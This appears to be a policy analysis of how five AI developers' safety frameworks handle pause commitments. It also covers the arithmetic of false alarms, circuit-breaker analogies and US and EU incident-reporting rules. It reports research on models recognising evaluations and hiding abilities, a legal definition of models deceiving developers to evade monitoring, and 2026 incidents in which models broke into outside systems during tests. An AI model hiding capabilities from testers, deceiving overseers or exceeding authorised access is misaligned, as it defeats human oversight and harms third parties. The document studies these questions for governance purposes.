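Five other large developers have published frameworks in which they promise not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The frameworks differ on whether development must stop until those safeguards are in place and on who decides. They are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Amazon published its framework for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and the other four date from February to June 2026.

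The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two thresholds that developers' frameworks apply in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the developer may continue. The five companies describe the dangerous abilities in some detail. For example, one of Amazon's thresholds is a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical or biological weapon. But they mostly define the second threshold with the word "acceptable", so whether work stops depends on who judges what is acceptable.

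| Developer | Trigger | Stated consequence | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold, set slightly below a "critical capability level" | A response plan, usually with more safeguards; at the critical level, no general release until the remaining risk is acceptable | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Governments, if a model at the critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
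| Meta | A High or Critical rating | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards before further development | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | The public, in a report on each major release; authorities, "as appropriate", about risks from internal use |
| xAI | A judgement that a risk is not acceptable | No development, release or use until it is | Not stated | Authorities, about incidents that the law requires xAI to report |
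| Microsoft | A high or critical rating, after general benchmarks have prompted deeper tests | Safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or low; a pause in development and deployment if Microsoft cannot find any | Executive officers or their delegates | The public, through the model's risk rating; regulators where the law requires it |
| Amazon | A critical capability threshold | No public release without safeguards | Senior leadership | The senior vice president over the model's developers, the chief security officer and lawyers; the public at launch |

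### Google DeepMind's alerts and response plans

Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It sets an alert threshold below each level to identify models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. This is the buffer that Karnofsky recommended.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind staff assess how close it is to the critical level and call in experts as needed. They then draw up a response plan, usually mainly safeguards against theft and misuse. If they find that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may instead move the alert threshold. That can be sensible, because an early test may turn out to be too easy. But JPMorgan also raised its value-at-risk limit during a breach. Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing a change to an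 alert threshold or having an outsider approve it.

The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would review and approve response plans: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. The current edition, version 3.1, names none of them. It leaves release decisions to an "appropriate governance function" and does not specify who approves response plans. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin". The councils may still do this work, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to it. The current edition also no longer mentions the possibility of putting development on hold if Google DeepMind cannot reduce the risk enough.

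At a critical level, a general release needs a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, while further development needs only adequate security. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold but may accept a lower one that matches what other developers apply to similar models. It can also count rivals' weak safeguards as a reason why its own release adds little risk. OpenAI has a similar clause but must announce publicly that it is using it, which Google DeepMind does not have to do.

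### The cyber alerts for two Gemini models

At least two of Google's models have reached an alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro reached the one for cyberattacks. In its risk modelling for this area, Google considers how far a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more capable in this area and also reached the alert threshold, but not the critical level. Google responded that it would "continue to deploy mitigations" (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*), and it released both models.

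This is how an early warning should work if the critical level really was some way off. But once two models in a row have passed the alert threshold, a third alert adds little information, and the only limit left is the critical level itself. For cyberattacks, a model reaches that level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which no single test can measure. Google DeepMind could make repeated alerts more useful by publishing an estimate each time of how far the model is from the critical level.

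### The case for choosing the response late

Developers who want this flexibility have good arguments. Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that cyber thresholds are hard to set and evaluate. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Microsoft screens its models only with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so it has to keep replacing them, and a limit tied to any one benchmark would soon be obsolete. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for its deeper assessments because they can suit different models and contexts.

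The right response also depends on the threat. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for a model that could help people build biological weapons, because the people who would gain most from stealing it have few resources and are unlikely to succeed. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences to limit the damage from a theft. It recommends much stronger security for a model that could replace whole teams of AI researchers, because a thief might use it to build far more powerful systems, but says the whole field must adopt this level of security. A company that fixed its safeguards years ahead could easily prepare for the wrong threat.

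These are good reasons to leave the choice of safeguards open, but not to continue work while staff are choosing. The crew of a nuclear plant may repair a broken diesel generator however they like, but they must shut down the reactor if they haven't finished in 72 hours. Google DeepMind could likewise remain free to choose its response plan and still set a deadline for putting it into effect.

### Promises to stop development

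Meta's July 2025 framework contained the bluntest promise of the five. A Critical rating meant "stop development", according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In April 2026 Meta replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "more rigorous", and in some ways it is, since it adds the risk of losing control of a model and commits Meta to detailed public reports.

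The new text still includes a conditional stop, under which Meta will continue developing a Critical model only once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". But the text's summary table requires only "acceptable levels" of risk, and limits the security measures for such a model to what is "commercially practicable".

Meta does not name a test that would trigger the stop. It picks evaluations to suit each model and the latest research instead of using a fixed set. The closest thing to a measurable trigger is a scenario in which a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more, and does so at significantly lower cost. Someone could build a test from this, but Meta doesn't specify how many flaws the model must find and exploit or how much lower the cost must be. The same scenario can also lead to a rating of High,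 if releasing the model could contribute substantially to it, or Critical, if merely continuing to develop the model could.

A model is also Critical if its release would enable a catastrophe that nothing else would, and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned release. If Meta decides that its safeguards will work, the model is not Critical under this criterion. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, assign the rating, and either can approve the release.

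Microsoft now makes the clearest promise. If it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its methods can manage the risk. The pause depends on Microsoft concluding that its safeguards have failed, not on a score, and Microsoft sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion. Engineers could keep trying new safeguards for months while training continued. Microsoft is also still working out how to set limits for loss of control and harmful manipulation, so its ratings cannot yet trigger a pause for either.

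Amazon promises only to withhold a release. The evaluation team must report a breach to senior leaders, including the executive whose team built the model, and senior leadership then makes the "go/no-go" decision. Amazon also publishes information about its evaluations, such as the assessment of its Nova 2.0 Lite model by Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026).

### xAI's numerical limits

Until June 2026, xAI had the most measurable limits of the five. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model:

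- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a private test developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- It had to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

Anyone with the results could tell whether a model had met xAI's two numerical limits, which is an advantage over a standard like "acceptable". But neither number measures how dangerous a model is. The first measures how often the model refuses, which Campos and colleagues would call a control indicator. xAI did not pair it with a limit on what the model could do if someone got past the refusals. The Future of Life Institute noted that neither number was linked to a specific threat or to particular safeguards.

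Even as a measure of refusals, 1 in 20 is less strict than it looks. Suppose each rewording of a dangerous question had a 5% chance of getting an answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 14 attempts would succeed is then

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 0.51.$$

Real attempts are not independent, and xAI also used filters, but a patient attacker gets many tries.

The honesty limit is weaker still. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model could lie under pressure in 49% of cases and still pass. Even one that scored well could pursue harmful goals in situations MASK doesn't cover.

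In December 2025 xAI still planned to add more numerical limits, but the framework it adopted on 30 June 2026 has none. xAI now promises to proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable, based on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. On paper, this promise covers more activities than the old limits, which applied only to deployment. But xAI does not publish its criteria or name who applies them. It "may" shut down a running system that would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk. The old numbers were poor proxies, but xAI should have kept them until it had better ones.

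### How independent assessors rate the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

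Governance had the widest gap between the median score, 20%, and the score the best practices combined would earn, 75%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development, and the researchers could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto.

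These percentages measure distance from one ideal. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also helped write the assessment. The researchers caution that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven specialists read evidence gathered up to 3 June on nine companies and graded the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The index does not grade pause commitments separately, and it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

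The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about deployment. It assessed xAI's August 2025 framework, which the company had already replaced in December. The later version kept the same two numerical thresholds, so the criticism still applied at this report's evidence cutoff.

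The index also draws on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the two assessments are not fully independent. Both mostly judge documents, which don't always show what a developer will do, as OpenAI's voluntary pauses of 2026 showed.

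## False alarms and the cost of automatic pauses

An automatic stop takes effect even when the indicator is wrong or stopping does more harm than good. In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced automatic halts to share trading and withdrew them within a week.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Chinese regulators responded to the crash in share prices in the summer of 2015 with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price movement. It took effect on 1 January 2016 and used the CSI 300, an index covering about 70% of the Chinese stock market by value. If the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, in either direction, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

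The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times. On Monday 4 January the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33 p.m., about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday 7 January it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the market opened, and 7% at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. By then shares had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

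Unlike in most of the cases described so far, nobody waived a halt, postponed it or disputed the measurement. But the regulator could still abolish the rule, and did after four trading days.

Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which a limit attracts prices towards it. Jian and colleagues trace the idea to Subrahmanyam's 1994 model. Traders who need to sell would normally spread their sales over time. If they expect a halt, they sell at once in case they can't later, and this makes the halt more likely.

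Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second futures prices from 18 December 2015 to 7 January 2016. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, especially downward ones. They found no such pattern in a comparison period when the index also made a large move but there was no circuit breaker. Traders' demand for immediate deals rose near the limit, but the supply of offers to trade did not. The chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility changed little, so the effect appeared in only one of the three forms they tested for. The circuit breaker had also operated for only four days.

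A spokesman for the regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) points to a six-month ban on sales by shareholders who owned more than 5% of a company. The ban was due to expire on 8 January, and some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, so traders had good reason to sell that week even without the circuit breaker. The circuit breaker probably did not start the sell-off, but the one-minute rush on 7 January suggests that it sped up the final stage.

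### Wider limits in the United States

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes much the same mistake by American exchanges in 1997. On 27 October they halted trading for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had fallen by 4.54%. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index reached the next limit, and the exchanges closed for the day with the index down 7.2%. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the exchanges, concluded that the limits were far too low, since the index had fallen by 4.54% or more on 11 earlier days since 1945. Many in the industry also thought that the prospect of an early close and the small gap between the limits had encouraged selling.

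Under the circuit-breaker rule that US stock exchanges last revised in 2012, trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall causes another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The index reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. It fell further after each halt, but its largest fall, 12.18% on 16 March, was short of the 13% limit.

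The Working Group, made up of exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry association, reported that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The academic study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most and helped stabilise the market.

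Other evidence is less favourable to automatic pauses. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes research by Hui Chen's team at MIT on trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. Volatility rose increasingly fast as prices approached a limit. Chen also saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working in March 2020, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

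A false alarm is much easier to accept when the first response is brief and the next limit is far away. The four American halts were false alarms if Chen is right, but the exchanges kept the rule and the Working Group recommended making it permanent. Each halt lasted 15 minutes, and the index would have had to fall another 13 percentage points to close the market for the day. In China, a further fall of two points was enough to close it.

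Chen recommends basing limits on how much prices normally move, and also looking for direct signs of a breakdown in trading. For an AI developer, this means setting a limit outside the range in which scores vary by chance. A developer also needs to guard against a version of the magnet effect, since a team that expects its model to fail the next test might rush to release it first. Applying the same consequence to released models would remove much of that incentive.

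### How often an AI alarm would be false

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real test. Suppose a developer runs a dangerous-capability test every month, and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a model is below the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46.$$

With five such tests a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises to about 95%. To reduce that chance to 5% for a single monthly test, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per test.

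Errors in real tests are often not independent. If a test's answers have leaked into a model's training data, for instance, the model may set off the same false alarm every month until someone replaces the test.

Now suppose that 2% of models truly cross the limit and the test catches 90% of them. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has crossed the limit | 18 | 2 | 20 |
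| Has not crossed the limit | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct ones because so few models cross the limit, even though the test is fairly accurate. A manager who receives one of these alarms can correctly say it is probably false.

That is not enough to justify continuing. Let *p* be the probability that the model has truly crossed the limit, *L* the harm expected if it has and work continues, and *C* the cost of a pause. If the pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

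$$pL>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

If the harm is 50 times the loss from pausing, a pause is justified when *p*, the probability that an alarm is real, exceeds 2%. At 27%, the developer should pause, even though almost three in four alarms are false. If the pause would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 4%, and pausing is still clearly right.

The test is useful despite its false alarms. Before the test, the probability of a crossing is 2%, the level at which pausing and continuing are equally good. An alarm raises the probability to 27%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%.

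A company may reach a different decision from the same evidence. Suppose it pays the full cost of a pause but would bear only 4% of the harm, with the rest falling on the public. Its own expected loss from a true crossing is then

$$0.04\times 50C=2C,$$

so it gains from pausing only if *p* exceeds 50%. At 27%, it continues. Nobody at the company has to misread the evidence or hide anything for this to happen. With these figures, the company would have to bear about 7.4% of the harm before an alarm made pausing worthwhile for it.

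*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly argues that developers should base misuse thresholds on expected harm. But it notes how little data there is on biological risks, so any value for *L* is a rough guess.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it counts a breach, but it will then miss more true crossings. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that missing a catastrophic danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends studies large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect at least 95% of the time, while accepting a 5% false-alarm rate. Among the 1,000 models, these rates would cut the missed crossings from two to one, but about 72% of alarms would still be false. The paper also warns that strict statistical corrections for running many tests, which reduce false alarms, can hide real risks.

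### What a paused training run costs

There are few published figures for the cost of a pause, and OpenAI gave no total for its measures in summer 2026. Fortune reported an expert estimate that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but this doesn't include the cost of the pause.

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that year and disclosed the pause around the beginning of September, according to Fortune (2026). The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

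OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the scale. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for released models. At those rates, two weeks of final training runs would use about $20 million of computing power, and two weeks of all research and development about $190 million.

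A pause could cost less than these estimates, because a developer can use the idle machines for other work. It could also cost much more, because the estimates date from 2024 and leave out losses from delayed sales and from falling behind competitors.

Even so, they make it possible to judge whether a harm of 50 times the cost of a pause is realistic. If a pause costs $190 million, *L* is about $10 billion. A true crossing would have that expected harm if it had a 5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and OpenAI's framework covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars. If delayed sales made the pause ten times as expensive, the probability of a true crossing needed to justify it would rise from 2% to about 20%, still below the 27% probability after an alarm. A pause of many months could cost too much to be justified.

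### Why capability scores are uncertain

The arithmetic assumes that a test's error rates are known. In practice, researchers have identified several sources of error, some of which raise the score while others lower it.

One source of false alarms is sampling error, which arises because a test includes only a limited number of questions. Suppose the limit is 60% on a test of 100 questions. A model that would answer 55% of all such questions correctly has about an 18% chance of scoring 60 or more by luck. A model that would answer 65% correctly has about a 12% chance of scoring below 60. With 400 questions, the weaker model's chance of causing a false alarm falls to about 2.5%.

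Larger tests are less of a solution when the dangerous event is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses tests that count how often a model gives a harmful answer. A model that does so for one prompt in 1,000 has about a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers in a 520-prompt test. To reduce that chance below 5%, testers would need about 3,000 prompts, compared with 299 if the model gave a harmful answer to one in 100. Kaur finds current public tests adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for the rarest, most catastrophic ones.

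Automated grading adds some error too, but it can be small. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examined how grading mistakes affected a biosecurity score for 32 models, using about 20,000 queries. The mistakes moved a model's score by at most 1.5 percentage points and never changed which models ranked as the most dangerous. Errors that small would matter only for a model whose score was very close to a limit.

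How hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities can matter much more than how many questions they ask. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set a limit for troubleshooting biology experiments at the error rate of human experts, 41.3%. The models' average error rate was close to this figure even though testers had made little effort to improve it. The report concluded that the models might already have passed the limit if testers had tried harder. Asking more questions in the same way would only have given a more precise estimate of what the models do when testers make little effort.

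Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it finds a randomly chosen test transcript more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

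A model that detects it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It may hide an ability or behave well because of the test, which leads to a missed crossing. It may also behave badly because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences, which can lead to a false alarm.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity in all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

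It is uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that stating they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. But it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

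These problems help explain why Anthropic's tests left it in a "zone of ambiguity". They also mean that developers cannot treat a clean result as proof of safety. Testers who make little effort miss dangers, which strengthens Karnofsky's case for a buffer. Because a buffer also causes more false alarms, developers need a response to alarms that they can sustain repeatedly.

### The Basel backtesting zones

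When bank supervisors check the risk models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need, they use a scheme that allows for error in both directions. The Basel Committee introduced it in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and a revised version is still in force.

Each day the bank calculates its value-at-risk, here the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Any day with a larger loss counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year, but it may produce more by chance.

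According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, supervisors who rejected every model with at least five exceptions would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models that cover only 97% of days when they should cover 99%. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4% but increase acceptance of these faulty models to 37.5%. No single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so the committee divided the results into three zones.

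| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a model covering 97% of days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 12.8% | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 65.1% | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 22.1% | 2.00 |

The multiplier determines how much capital the bank must hold for a given amount of measured risk. Five exceptions raise it by about 13%, and ten raise it by a third. Before acting in the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model, but the supervisor normally still raises the multiplier. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically or may forbid the bank to use the model.

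The strongest response is automatic only for results that an accurate model would almost never produce. In the amber zone the evidence is ambiguous, but the bank usually faces some penalty anyway, so it has a reason to fix its model before the evidence is conclusive.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* adds two rules that AI developers could copy. Banks must document and explain every exception, and a day counts as an exception if the bank cannot calculate its estimate or its profit and loss. A version of the second rule for AI would treat a missed or invalid test as an alarm. This would remove the incentive to put off testing, which the leakage limits at Davis-Besse failed to do.

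AI developers cannot copy the scheme exactly, because it relies on 250 observed outcomes a year and they cannot wait for that many catastrophes. They could instead define zones by test score. On the 100-question test with a limit of 60, scores below 50 might be green, 50 to 69 amber, and 70 or more red. A model whose true success rate was exactly 60% would score in the green zone less than 2% of the time. Weak testing would still cause errors, so the developer might need to lower the boundaries.

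### A second test and a short first pause

A confirmatory test can separate many false alarms from true ones. Suppose that after an alarm from the illustrative test, the developer runs a second, independent test with the same error rates. If it also gives an alarm, the probability of a true crossing rises from 27% to about 87%. Pausing is then in the public's interest and also in the company's, since even a company that bears only 4% of the harm gains from pausing once the probability exceeds 50%.

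A clean second result lowers the probability of a true crossing to about 3.7%, which is still above the 2% bar. On these figures the developer should stay paused, even though the alarm was very probably false. To justify resuming, the second test would have to catch about 95% of true crossings, with the same 5% false-alarm rate. A confirmatory test should therefore catch more true crossings than the test it checks.

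The second test should also differ from the first. Repeating a test whose answers have leaked, or which the model recognises, largely repeats the error. OpenAI avoided this by rebuilding its cyber test for Astra. Kaur shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that skilled attackers succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If one attempt fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Attackers who succeed equally often against safe and dangerous models provide no evidence, however high their success rate.

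Work should stop while the second test runs, because otherwise the developer has an incentive to run it slowly. The length of this first pause largely determines how much training time the developer loses to false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces an average of 0.6 false alarms a year. If each leads to a one-week pause, the developer loses about four days of training a year, compared with nearly eight weeks if each pause lasts three months. A short pause also puts less pressure on managers to dispute the alarm and makes staff less likely to get into the habit of overriding alarms.

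After that, the response can grow with the evidence. An alarm might stop the training run for a week, a second alarm might extend the pause until the required safeguards are in place, and an outside body might then have to approve the restart. The limits that trigger each step need to be far enough apart that a model rarely moves from one to the next by chance. On a 100-question test, luck commonly moves a score by about five points, so a short pause at 60 and an indefinite one at 62 would repeat the mistake China made with its 5% and 7% limits.

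## Mandatory notification of regulators and proposals for a power to stop

A developer loses training time even in a one-week pause, whereas notifying a regulator does not interrupt any work. The developer can therefore send a notice after every alarm, including false ones, and lose little more than the staff time needed to write it.

The arithmetic used for pauses shows how large the difference is. Let *N* be the cost of a notice and *r* the share of the harm *L* that the notice helps to prevent. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, a notice is worthwhile when

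$$p\,r\,L>N,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{N}{rL}.$$

Suppose a notice costs $50,000, a true crossing has an expected harm of $10 billion, and an informed government could prevent 1% of that harm. The notice is worth sending if the alarm has more than a 0.05% chance of being real. A $190 million pause that prevented all the harm would be worth it if that chance were above about 2%.

A duty to notify also takes away the company's control over who knows about a breach, so managers can't settle it privately. They still have some reason not to declare a breach if a regulator will hear of it, but much less than if declaring it stopped their training runs.

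The weak point is *r*, which is close to zero if the recipient does nothing with the notice. In that case, even a notice that is easy to send achieves little.

### Four sets of reporting rules

California was the first American state to make developers of the most advanced models report incidents. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The European Union has its own rules in the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

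| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Any suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
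| Illinois, SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| EU AI Act | A model large enough for the Act to presume "systemic risk" | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU AI Act and code | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

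*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York deadline and calls it a marked departure from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines and reports that the law's main duties take effect in January 2028.

The reports are short. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a New York report must give the event's date, a plain description of it, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four items, and so does Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

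The penalties differ far more than the forms do. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI spent $1 million on computing for research and development in less than two hours, on average. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

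California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its fines for failing to do so apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trained a model of the same size could ignore the deadline without risking this fine.

### Whether a crossed threshold is reportable

In California, a model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold does not by that fact cause a reportable incident. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

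- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

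"Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Three of the four events require harm to have already occurred, so only the fourth can give a warning beforehand.

The state learns of a crossed threshold through slower channels. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer writes to the office to set another "reasonable schedule".

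Disclosure under California's law could be slow. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. If OpenAI had said nothing, the law would have required a public summary only when it released the model on 3 September. The internal-use summary might have come earlier or later, depending on where August fell in the reporting cycle.

SB 53 could make thresholds matter more because it requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks and lets the state fine them if they don't. A company that promises in its framework to notify the government of every threshold breach is therefore bound by that promise in California. It can still amend the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law gives some legal force to commitments that used to rest on reputation alone, though it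 also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The EU does require developers to report a crossed threshold, but the threshold is crude. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. This measure leaves little room for argument, and the notice can usefully arrive before training ends. But the Commission learns from the notice only that a large model exists or soon will, not how well the model can attack a computer network.

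American nuclear plants must report much sooner and for much less serious events, even when nobody has been hurt. Under 10 CFR 50.72, an operator must tell the NRC within four hours of starting a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications. A companion rule requires a written report within 60 days if the plant has operated in a condition the specifications prohibit.

### The testing incidents of summer 2026

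Between July and September 2026, developers and news organisations disclosed that models from four companies had entered real outside systems during tests. These incidents are the best available evidence of how well the reporting rules work in practice.

OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face and four other services in July. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September and assessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). UK government testers reported another involving a Claude model. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

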